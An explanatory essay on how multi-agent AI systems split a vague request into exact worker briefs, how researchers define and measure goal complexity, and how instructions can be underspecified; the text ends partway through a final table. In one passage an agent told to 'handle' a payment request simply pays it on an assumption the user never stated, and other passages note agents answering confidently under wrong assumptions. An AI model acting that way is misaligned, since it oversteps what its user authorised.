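# Goal complexity and underspecification when AI agents divide a task among themselves

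## A broad request, many narrow instructions

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs that carry out one task by dividing it among themselves. In a common design, one program receives a person's request, splits it into smaller tasks, passes these to other programs and combines their results. The request is often short and vague, but the smaller tasks tend to be exact because the programs that receive them have little to go on besides their instructions. To turn the request into exact tasks, a person or program has to decide what it means.

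Take a town library that asks such a system to "make our website easier for older readers before spring". The program in charge sends out four instructions:

- List the 20 pages with the most visits over the past year.
- Measure the contrast between text and background on those pages, and report every passage below a ratio of 4.5 to 1.
- Rewrite the pages on opening hours, borrowing and room booking so that a reader with eight years of schooling can follow them.
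- Run the site's automated tests on the changed pages and report every failure.

Two people who separately followed any one of these instructions would produce much the same result, apart from some wording on the rewritten pages, and the library could check it. The broad request is much more open to interpretation. "Older" could mean over 60 or over 80, and a retired engineer with good eyesight needs a different website from someone of 88 who has never booked anything online. "Easier" could mean larger type, fewer clicks, plainer words or a telephone number at the top of every page. The library also hasn't said whether other readers may lose features. Removing the advanced catalogue search would simplify the front page for some visitors but make the site far less useful to a local historian.

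None of the four instructions covers any of this, but the finished website will reflect some answer to each point. The list of pages already favors one answer because it ranks them by total visits, and the pages that older readers fail to reach may rank low.

### Agents, orchestrators and workers

These programs are language-model agents. A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that can also act, using tools that developers have connected it to, such as a search engine, a file editor or a command line. The model chooses a tool, receives the result and uses it to choose what to do next, repeating this loop until the task is finished or the agent reaches a set limit. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process itself. It calls a system a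 "workflow" if programmers have coded the path in advance.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several agents that run with separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by code. An agent's context is the text the model works from at a given moment: its instructions, the exchange so far, and the results of its tool calls. The agents can all use the same model. The library's whole system, for example, could run on copies of a single model, each started with different text.

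The orchestrator is the agent that divides the request, instructs the other agents and combines their results. A worker (many developers say "subagent") is an agent that carries out one of the tasks and reports back. Its brief is the instruction and context it receives. A handoff occurs each time one agent passes a brief, summary or result to another. The top-level goal is the objective the whole system receives before the orchestrator divides the work, which here is the library's request.

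Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, wrote down exactly what crosses the boundary between orchestrator and worker in a system for hard research questions. To the orchestrator, calling a worker is one more tool call. It submits a brief $b$, which starts a separate run:

$$H^{\text{sub}} = (b, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_S, a_S, o_S), r)$$

Each triple holds a piece of reasoning $\tau$, an action $a$ and its result $o$; $r$ is the worker's final report. The run depends only on the brief $b$, so the worker sees nothing from the orchestrator's history unless the orchestrator has written it into the brief. The orchestrator gets back only $r$, not the pages the worker opened or the leads it dropped. In the library's case, the worker that measures contrast would have twenty addresses and a threshold, but not the words "older readers" unless the orchestrator had copied them in.

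In one published SearchSwarm run, for example, a user asked for an Australian motorway that fits seven clues, one of which was that its "lead construction consortium" had earlier completed the first segment of a national rail upgrade. The orchestrator sent out three workers, and all three identified the Coomera Connector in Queensland. When the orchestrator reviewed their reports, it found that the road and the railway had different consortia, though one company, Fulton Hogan, belonged to both. It then asked another worker whether Fulton Hogan had led the railway venture, whether it leads the road venture and which firms make up the road venture, and supplied five search phrases. The brief left out the user's question, so the worker only had to answer these specific questions. The worker reported that Fulton Hogan led both ventures, and the orchestrator counted the clue as satisfied by interpreting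 the user's ambiguous "consortium" as the company leading it.

Developers differ on how much a brief should contain. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe it as a contract with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. Lan and colleagues instruct their orchestrator to also explain why the subtask matters, what the investigation has established, what remains uncertain and what has been ruled out, because workers given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or recheck known facts. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without workers, 50.0 with a plain delegation tool and 57.7 with the full set of instructions. Those instructions also pushed the model to delegate more often and required workers to cite their sources, so better briefs may explain only part of the gain.

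A worker may also start with more than its brief. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most workers in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, have no access to the user's conversation. They work from a message that the main agent writes, but they usually also load the project's standing instruction files. If the library's staff had put "keep the large-print catalogue" in such a file, the worker that rewrites pages would begin with that rule in its context. Two built-in types of worker, one for exploring files and one for gathering material before a plan, skip the files to save time and money, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that has to reach the worker. Another option, the fork, gives a worker the whole conversation. Designers can therefore adjust how much of the top-level goal a worker has access to.

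### Why developers divide the work

Anthropic names three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one. The first is when a model's context would fill with material irrelevant to the current step, which can make its answers worse. A separate worker can read that material instead. For example, a customer-support agent may have to look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history would add more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the agent's context, but a worker that reads the history separately can return just the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The library's orchestrator would similarly get back twenty lines instead of a year of visitor logs.

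Developers also divide tasks so that agents can work in parallel. One worker can check contrast while another rewrites the borrowing page. The main benefit Anthropic reports is wider coverage, and the system often takes longer overall than a single agent because it does so much more computation. The last reason is specialisation. An agent with twenty or more tools has trouble picking the right one, and instructions for different roles can conflict, so developers give each worker a few tools and a role that suits them.

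In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, software engineer Rahul Garg (2026) argues that protecting the orchestrator's context matters more than speed. He describes a programming session with four workers in which a simple progress check pulled tens of thousands of tokens of raw transcript into the orchestrator's context, where they stayed for every later turn. Garg concludes that workers should be disposable, with their failed attempts and repeated file reads kept out of the main thread, and that only the orchestrator accumulates an understanding of the whole. He bases this on a handful of sessions and calls it a belief, not a measurement. Still, the imbalance follows from how these systems work, because a worker that starts with a fresh context avoids the noise but doesn't know the reasons for the task unless someone supplies them.

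According to Anthropic, dividing a task among agents usually takes 3 to 10 times as many tokens as giving an equivalent task to a single agent. Anthropic has also seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better instructions for one agent worked just as well. The developer might well choose to give the library's request to one agent rather than five, but the request is the same either way.

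### Who does the dividing

In the library example, an orchestrator splits the request on the spot. In other systems, someone or something else splits it, which affects who interprets the request.

In a fixed pipeline, people write the sequence of steps in advance and a model carries out each step. A web contractor might sell libraries a script that lists the busiest pages, checks their contrast, simplifies their wording and tests the result. The contractor would have decided what "easier" covers before this library had asked for anything. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) introduced a middle option, in which the model itself writes the pipeline as a script for the task at hand, and the script directs many workers in the background. Anthropic recommends this for jobs too large for one conversation to coordinate, and for users who want a plan they can read and run again.

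Orchestrators can also sit beneath other orchestrators. By default, Claude Code allows up to three layers of workers below the main conversation. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* gives the example of a middle-level agent whose entire brief is "Build the search feature". That agent splits the job among its own workers, and the agent at the top never has the details. So a brief can itself be broad, and the agent that receives it may do much of the interpreting.

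Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a nested system of this sort for an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes planners that create tasks and can start sub-planners for particular areas, workers that each complete a task without considering the larger picture, and a judge that decides after every cycle whether to continue. The agents worked on building a web browser from scratch for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

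In the loosest arrangement, agents work as peers from a shared task board. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a version in which a lead agent fills a task list, and the others claim items from it and message one another. Some teams have no lead. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, capable of building the Linux kernel, for about $20,000. Each agent decided for itself what to do next and claimed a task by writing a small text file (InfoQ, 2026).

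Cursor had less success with agents working as equals. In Lin's account of an earlier design, twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three while they waited for access to a shared file. Even after the engineers changed the locking, the agents kept to small, safe edits and avoided the hard problems. The two projects differed in too many ways to support a general conclusion about peer agents, but Carlini's agents did have a clear test of success, which was whether their compiler could build Linux. "Easier for older readers" comes with no such test, so a team of equals would have to find one or work without it. Many systems in use combine peer agents with an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) mentions a common hybrid in which an orchestrator runs the overall job and hands one part of it to agents that write to a shared store.

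### Two questions about the system's goal

The library's request is underspecified, in that the request and its context leave open what the system is to achieve and how. The librarian could have settled the open points when typing the request, the programmers when writing the orchestrator's standing instructions, the orchestrator when drafting the briefs, a worker when choosing between a short word and an accurate one, or whichever agent put the pieces together at the end. The website may also go live with an answer that nobody deliberately chose.

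The other question is whether per-member assessment, which scores each agent separately, understates the complexity of the system's goal. Goal complexity is, roughly, how demanding a goal is in its structure, length, constraints and trade-offs. The worker that checks contrast applies one threshold to twenty pages and has nothing to weigh against anything else. The goal of the worker that runs the tests is hardly more complex. The system has to balance the convenience of older readers against the historian's catalogue search, but that trade-off isn't in any worker's brief. An assessor who scored only the workers would find four modest goals and could easily conclude that the system is doing nothing complicated. Whole-system assessment would include the trade-off, because it scores the system as one unit, from the request it receives to the result it delivers.

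But the orchestrator is also a member of the system, and it received the library's full request. If an assessor scores it along with the workers, the gap between the two methods may close. This argument is weaker for a fixed pipeline, where there may be no agent that receives the full request, and for nested systems, where several agents each hold part of it. People can also disagree about how many members a system has. Lan and colleagues regard their system as a single agent that manages its context well, because every worker is the same model started afresh.

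## What makes a goal complex

To compare the workers' goals with the system's goal, an assessor needs a way to score them. Since 2023, researchers have proposed definitions, levels and measures of goal complexity, mainly to help governments and companies decide how closely to supervise an AI agent. Different proposals can rank the same two goals in opposite orders, and most score what an agent could do, regardless of its current goal.

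### Difficulty, range and structure

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) lists goal complexity as one of four components of "agenticness", which is roughly how well a system handles hard goals in varied surroundings with little supervision. Goal complexity depends on how hard the system's goal would be for a human to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. By this standard, a system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than one that can only label each question "programming" or "law".

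The definition includes two quantities, the difficulty of a goal and the range of goals a system can pursue, and the system that answers questions rates higher on both. A chess program can pursue a goal that no human could achieve, but it has only that one. A voice assistant that sets timers, plays songs and reads out the weather has many goals, all of which a child could manage. Shavit and colleagues give no rule for combining the two quantities, so their definition doesn't settle which of these systems has the greater goal complexity. They also describe agenticness as distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with counting range as part of agenticness.

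In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) separate range from goal complexity and call it generality. Their other two dimensions are autonomy and efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment). They divide goal complexity into six levels. They score four systems, whose language models date from 2022 and 2024.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems at this level |
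|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal, so it isn't an agent | |
| GC.1 | Pursue one goal fairly directly | |
| GC.2 | Pursue one goal through a more complex series of actions | AlphaGo |
| GC.3 | Split a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4 | Split a complex goal into many subgoals, possibly hard ones, that it has to balance and put in order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; Waymo's self-driving car |
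| GC.5 | Do all of this, create its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified objectives | |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at GC.2 because its only aim is to maximize its chance of winning. The Waymo car is two levels higher because it plans a route, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. The levels therefore depend more on how many parts a goal has and how they fit together than on how hard it is. Beating the world's best Go players is much harder for a human than most of what people asked ChatGPT-3.5 to do, so AlphaGo's goal would rank above the chatbot's on Shavit and colleagues' question about difficulty.

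The scale includes interpreting an underspecified objective only at GC.5, the level for agents that can create their own goals without limit. The library's orchestrator has to split a request into subgoals (GC.3) and perhaps balance older readers against the local historian (GC.4), but it also has to decide what "easier" means, which is GC.5. This placement is odd, because people gave ChatGPT-3.5 vague requests every day and it answered them under some interpretation. Its score of GC.3 makes sense only if "interpret" means something more demanding than settling on a meaning, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't explain what that would be. Treating underspecification as a separate dimension is simpler, since a goal can be vague but simple, like "tidy up this page", or complex but mostly exact, like a tax return.

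### Ways to measure a goal

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several possible measures of goal complexity, but they did not derive their levels from a measurement. They say that choosing and validating a measure remains a large task.

The most concrete measure is plan length, the number of steps needed to achieve the goal, compared with the number a human would typically need for a similar task. A person doing the library's contrast check would open twenty pages, measure each and write down the failures, which makes about sixty steps. A related measure is the number of layers in a hierarchical plan, which has broad aims at the top, subgoals in the middle and actions at the bottom. More layers suggest a more complex goal, although a developer can add a layer by inserting another orchestrator without changing the request.

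An assessor could also count objectives and constraints. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a drone that has to search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Each added objective can create trade-offs, and a constraint such as "without removing any feature" rules out some easy solutions.

Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest complete description of the goal and of the conditions for achieving it. For a piece of text $x$ and a fixed programming language $U$,

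$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ that prints $x$. "Check pages 1 to 20" has a shorter description than a list of twenty unrelated addresses, even though the work is the same. No general procedure can calculate $K$ exactly, so in practice an assessor can only show that a goal is at most as complex as the shortest description found so far.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the intended outcome is. If an observer gives the possible outcomes probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

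$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If "easier for older readers" has eight equally likely meanings, its entropy is 3 bits. The contrast threshold of 4.5 to 1 has only one meaning, so its entropy is zero. The request's entropy is also zero for the librarian who typed it if she knows exactly what she meant. Used this way, entropy partly measures underspecification, and it depends on who is interpreting the request.

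Computational cost is the time and memory an algorithm would need to achieve the goal. Lastly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest looking at interaction, meaning how many parts affect one another and how far the whole differs from the sum of its parts. The library's goal is fairly complex in this sense because a simpler front page may help one reader but lead another to phone the library, which takes up staff time.

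*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) scores the complexity of whole sets of tasks from 0 to 1. The score combines how strictly the steps depend on one another, how fast the situation changes during the task, and how much worse several agents do than one. A set of financial tasks with parts that agents can handle in parallel scores low on dependence, while PlanCraft, a planning test where agents must satisfy constraints in sequence, scores high. Because the score partly measures how badly teams of agents do, it can't be used as an independent explanation of why they do badly.

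### A million easy moves and one hard number

These measures can disagree sharply. The clearest case is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which divided one puzzle among more than a million agents.

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so the 20 disks in the experiment required 1,048,575. Each agent made a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, the aim of the whole puzzle, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy:

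- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The agent returned its move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next agent.

Any mistake would have spoiled the solution, and an agent that errs once in a thousand moves would almost certainly fail long before the end. Meyerson and colleagues therefore ran several agents on each move and accepted an answer only when it led every other answer by $k$ votes. If each agent is right with probability $p$, its errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing $s$ moves without error is

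$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With one error per thousand answers and 1,048,575 moves, the chance of getting every move right is almost zero for $k=1$, about 35% for $k=2$ and 99.9% for $k=3$. In practice, errors were not fully independent. The model repeatedly made the same mistake on some moves, especially in rambling or badly formatted answers, so the program discarded such answers before counting votes. With $k=3$, the small model GPT-4.1 mini got every move right.

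Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use choosing an interest rate for a national economy as an example of an intuitively complex goal, in contrast to the simple goal of switching off a light.

| Measure | Puzzle with 20 disks | Choosing an interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan length | 1,048,575 moves | Some weeks of analysis and one decision |
| Objectives and constraints | One objective, fixed rules, no trade-offs | Stable prices, jobs and sound banks, which can conflict |
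| Shortest description | A few lines | A few words as a request, but much longer with a full account of what makes a rate correct |
| Entropy | Zero, because only one final position counts | High, because experts disagree about the right rate |
| Computational cost | Tiny for each move, large only because there are so many | Unknown until someone chooses a model of the economy |
| Interaction among parts | Each move depends on the position before it | Households, firms and markets react to the rate and to one another |

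The puzzle is far more complex when measured by plan length, but setting the interest rate is more complex when measured by objectives or entropy. Description length barely changes with the size of the puzzle. Going from 20 disks to 40 multiplies the number of moves by about a million but changes only one number in the instructions. The computation needed to set the interest rate depends on how much someone has already decided. A central bank that followed a fixed formula based on inflation and unemployment would need only a line of arithmetic, because whoever chose the formula had already done the difficult part.

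Each agent's share of the puzzle's complexity also depends on the measure. An agent's task is about a millionth of the whole by plan length, but roughly as complex as the whole puzzle by description length, because every prompt includes the overall aim, the rules and the strategy.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (coming up with one). They provided the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, so their result is about execution. It is good evidence that agents with tiny tasks can together achieve a very long goal, but only when the goal is fully specified. The voting method also relies on each step having one right answer. Two agents asked to make a page "easier" might write different pages that are both good, and a vote that counts only exact matches could not choose between them. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that insight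 would require looser matching. In a preliminary experiment, their agents also proposed and voted on ways to split up multiplications, and with enough votes they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers, but each of those problems still had exactly one correct result.

### Why P and NP do not grade single goals

In footnotes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link most of their levels to classes from computational complexity theory: GC.1 to P, GC.3 and GC.4 to NP, and GC.5 to problems beyond the usual classes, such as undecidable ones. They leave out GC.2 and qualify the links with words like "typically" and "often". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, moves these links into the main table of levels and also assigns P to GC.2.

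P and NP are classes of problems, where a problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, usually an infinite one. A problem is in P if some algorithm can answer every question in it within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check within such a limit. Every problem in P is also in NP, so placing a problem in NP doesn't show that it is hard.

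An agent usually faces a single question rather than a family of questions. Suppose the library wants the shortest route for a van that starts at one of 12 branches, visits the others and returns. For an arbitrary number of branches, deciding whether there is a route below a given length is one of the hardest problems in NP. But 12 branches allow only 19,958,400 different round trips, and a laptop can try them all. For any single question, a trivial program exists that just prints the correct answer. Finding that program may be very hard, but the theory doesn't measure that difficulty, because it describes how the computing resources needed grow as questions get longer.

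The levels don't match the complexity classes for families of goals either. Computer scientists have proved that deciding who can force a win at Go, on boards of any size and under Japanese rules, is outside P, but AlphaGo is at GC.2, the level to which Lassiter and Bent assign P. Writing out the moves for $n$ disks in the Towers of Hanoi takes exponential time in $n$ because the list is that long, even though the strategy is simple enough for a child to follow.

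The link between GC.5 and undecidable problems is the least convincing. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop. No agent that runs on a computer can solve this in general, whatever its level, so it makes no sense as a benchmark for the highest level. The question is also exact, whereas "easier for older readers" is difficult because it isn't exact until someone decides what counts as easier.

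### The goal an agent has and the goals it could pursue

An assessor can apply any complexity measure to an agent in two ways. On the assigned-goal reading, the agent's score is the complexity of the goal it is working on, while on the ability reading it is the complexity of the most complex goal the agent could pursue. The library's contrast-checking worker scores about GC.1 on the assigned-goal reading. If it runs on the same model as the orchestrator, with similar memory, the two agents score about the same on the ability reading. The choice of reading can therefore largely determine the results of per-member assessment.

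Kasirzadeh and Gabriel word their levels as abilities. GC.1 to GC.4 each begin with what the agent "is able to" do, and GC.5 adds further things it "can" do. Yet their advice on oversight often depends on the assigned goal. For an agent that summarizes documents, whose goal they describe as simple (GC.1), they suggest comparing its summaries with human ones. A developer could build that agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they place at GC.4, and the same check would still be reasonable because the agent's job is to summarize. Shavit and colleagues' definition covers both assigned goals and abilities. Their question about difficulty concerns the goal the system has, including instructions from a user, while their question about range concerns the goals it could achieve.

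There are good reasons to define goal complexity either by the goals an agent is able to pursue or by the goal it has been assigned. A regulator who has to classify a product before its release can test its abilities but can't know what every user will ask for. Ability also matters if an agent may depart from its instructions. Someone checking finished work needs to know the assigned goal, because that determines what to check.

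The million-step system complicates both readings. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, counts a system as an agent only if it affects its environment, plans over several steps to pursue objectives, and keeps track of the situation between interactions. Each agent in Meyerson and colleagues' system chose one move and kept no information afterwards. By Bent's criteria, none of them was an agent, so an assessor could score only the system as a whole.

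Most work from 2026 treats goal complexity as an ability of the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 tools, defines it as the ability to pursue high-level objectives by splitting them up and adapting plans over long periods. According to Stein, this depends on the agent's context window, memory and underlying model, not on its tools. The assigned task doesn't affect the score either, so an agent told to check one page would score the same as an identical agent told to redesign the site. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly disagree about tools because they think access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity. Stein's data can't settle this because the study didn't measure goal complexity.

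Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, also define goal complexity as an ability, but they reviewed benchmarks for other features, such as realistic tasks and cost reporting. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) takes its definition of an agent from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The researchers varied only the agents' autonomy between scenarios, so their results don't show whether goal complexity affects how people assign causal responsibility.

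*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made goal complexity an entry requirement for its catalog of 30 agents. An agent had to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. This requirement also tests ability, and three calls is a very short minimum plan. The library's contrast-checking worker could make twenty calls without weighing one aim against another. The index puts the handling of underspecified instructions under generality, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at the top of goal complexity.

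In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 articles, Raji and Bashir (2026) describe two main approaches to classifying agentic AI. One of them, autonomous goal pursuit, also concerns an agent's ability to complete a complex task independently to achieve a particular goal. Lassiter and Bent list plan length, layered planning and multiple objectives as ways to evaluate goal complexity. They give a formula for the share of tasks an agent completes, but none for goal complexity. An assessor comparing the complexity of the library's four briefs with that of its original request would still have to choose and justify a measure.

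## What it means for a goal to be underspecified

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines underspecification as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it. It is one of four characteristics they associate with greater agency. Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to enter queries, choose papers, read them, follow up their bibliographies and write the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues compare this to principal-agent theory, in which one party delegates a task to another and leaves the method open. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalog of AI agents, uses their definition.

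By 2026, many researchers were using "underspecified" to describe instructions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a query as underspecified if the query and its context don't contain enough information to determine which actions the user intends. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask what to do. If it simply pays, it acts on an assumption the user never stated.

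The 2023 definition is about how a system reaches a goal, so a system can score high on it even when the goal itself is definite. Carlini's agents, for instance, worked out for themselves how to write a compiler, but there was a definite test of whether it could build Linux. An instruction can also leave the goal open when the system has no freedom in how to act. Suppose the library's web contractor wrote a script that doubles the type size whenever somebody enters "make this page easier". The script would have almost no underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense, because a programmer fixed every step, but the request would still leave open what "easier" means.

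Taken literally, She and colleagues' definition also covers the means of reaching a goal. An instruction to check twenty pages doesn't determine a single sequence of actions, since a worker can go from first to last or in reverse, but nobody at the library would care about the order. The definition is useful only if it ignores differences that don't matter to the user. Foster (2026) writes about both means and goals in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: agents work out courses of action that nobody specified in advance, and their goals are often underspecified or in conflict.

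In practice, means and ends are hard to separate. Suppose the orchestrator enlarges the type. If the library has already decided that "easier" means more people over 70 manage to book a room online, larger type is a means, and the library can count bookings to check whether it worked. If the library hasn't decided, larger type becomes part of what "easier" means on this website. The same is true of the literature review. Chan and colleagues note that the user of the more agentic system couldn't specify which papers are relevant, but the choice of papers largely determines what the review is about.

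*Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a philosophy dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, is about decisions of this kind. Making an end more concrete before acting on it often helps, but the best way to do so depends partly on other ends, some of which may conflict. The difficulty is to avoid choosing arbitrarily. The library presumably wants to serve its local historian as well as its older readers, so an orchestrator that knows only about the older readers has less to guide its choice.

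### Ambiguity, vagueness and difficulty

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A vague word has borderline cases, according to the same encyclopedia's entry on *Vagueness*. "Bald" is vague because some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. But a speaker can leave something open without using an ambiguous or vague word. If someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says they will visit "one of my sisters", the meaning is clear, but the listener doesn't know which city they will visit.

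A goal can also be difficult without being underspecified. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on software for visual data analysis, contrasts textbook mathematics problems, which have clear starting points and goals, with problems whose goals are vague or contradictory. It notes that the clear problems can be difficult too. A theorem may go unproved for a century even though mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

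Researchers who study agents disagree about how ambiguity relates to underspecification. She et al. treat ambiguity as a property of language, whereas underspecification also depends on context. "Send it to the usual branch" may be enough for a longtime colleague but not for an agent that has just started. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) treats ambiguity as one form of underspecification and missing information as the other. One of its tasks asks for the number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for a suitable summary. In the version with missing information, the user names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

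*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It calls a request semantically ambiguous if it allows several valid interpretations, each with its own complete answer, and underspecified only if it lacks information an agent must have to solve the task. By that definition, the library's request probably isn't underspecified, since an agent could deliver a complete website under any of a dozen interpretations of "easier". The definition seems too narrow for a request whose main problem is that nobody has chosen among the interpretations. She and colleagues' definition fits it better.

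### Four kinds of missing information

LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) is a method for removing information from complete instructions to see how agents manage without it. Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company and identified four kinds of missing information.

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no reader or length |
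| Constraint | Which rule, threshold or method to apply | "List top customers", with no measure of "top" |
| Input | Which file, data source or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | Background needed to interpret the request | "Send the report to the team", with no indication of which team |

These kinds don't correspond exactly to ends and means. Pu and colleagues classify "top" as a constraint, meaning the agent knows what to do but lacks a specific parameter. Yet ranking customers by revenue could produce an entirely different list from ranking them by number of purchases.

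To create incomplete tasks, Pu and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, break each instruction into small pieces of information. The model gave every piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would fail if an agent used the wrong value, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the right value from other clues. Pu and colleagues then ranked the pieces by

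$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

An output filename scores 1 if the agent has to get it exactly right and cannot guess it. An input file scores at most 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing a folder's contents.

The model could delete a piece of an instruction or replace it with vague language or a generic phrase. One instruction was to color a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with the exact color code given. Deletion left only an instruction to change the color. The vague replacement was "a specific shade of blue", and the generic one was "an appropriate color".

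Because the model's scores were only predictions, Pu and colleagues also ran agents on each incomplete task several times. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if every attempt reached the same successful result. They discarded any version that had become a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can do without more information.

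Pu and colleagues deleted information from 13 office tasks to make 233 incomplete versions. Of these, 146 had outcome-critical gaps, 54 had divergent gaps, 15 had benign gaps and 18 were new tasks. When they used vague wording instead, the number of outcome-critical gaps rose to 173. They suggest that phrases like "the file" often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while an omission may be easier to notice.

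The final benchmark contains 285 incomplete tasks from three existing tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over four or five models from late 2025. For the last column, agents could question a language model that simulated a user. It knew the original instruction and answered only questions about the missing information.

| Test | Complete instruction | Information removed | Information removed, but agent can ask |
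|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91 | 73 | 79 |
| TheAgentCompany (office tasks) | 66 | 30 | 37 |

MCP-Atlas provides the cleanest comparison because each incomplete task comes from a different original. The size of the drop partly reflects the researchers' choice of outcome-critical gaps for half of the MCP-Atlas tasks. On that half, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the original tasks but only 14% of the incomplete ones, or 70% when it could ask questions. On the tasks with benign gaps, it solved 90% without asking.

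The kind of missing information that hurt performance most varied by benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, every model did worst when part of the goal was missing. On MCP-Atlas, missing constraints hurt four of the five models most. Missing context had little effect there, but only 12 tasks lacked context.

Models also differed in how often they asked questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and solved 22 percentage points more tasks as a result, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The number of questions also depended on how the instructions described the user. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described the user as waiting to answer and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive.

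Whether a gap in an instruction matters depends partly on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the outcome-critical group without asking any questions, so an agent can sometimes succeed without the missing information.

LHAW also relies on a complete original instruction, so the researchers know what the imaginary user wanted. The library has no such original, and if the librarian has never thought about the historian, the missing information can't be restored because it never existed.

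Users often add important details only after they see an answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. The junior researchers reworded 203 questions after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the last version contained information that the first did not. Of those 176, 45% added a limit such as a period or place, 37% a precise term, and 33% a preference about the answer. The junior researchers may have had some of these details in mind from the start, but Wen and colleagues point out that people often don't yet understand what they need, or lack the knowledge to express it.

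Wen and colleagues also removed such details from test questions. The agents usually answered without noticing the omission, and their answers were less useful for the original need. The researchers checked citations for two of the agents and found that the sources still supported the answers about as well as before. A reader who checked only the citations could easily miss that the agent had answered a different question.

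### Openness and complexity

Openness and complexity can combine in four ways:

| | Fully specified | Loosely specified |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Check whether the text on one page has a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 | Change one spreadsheet header to "an appropriate color" |
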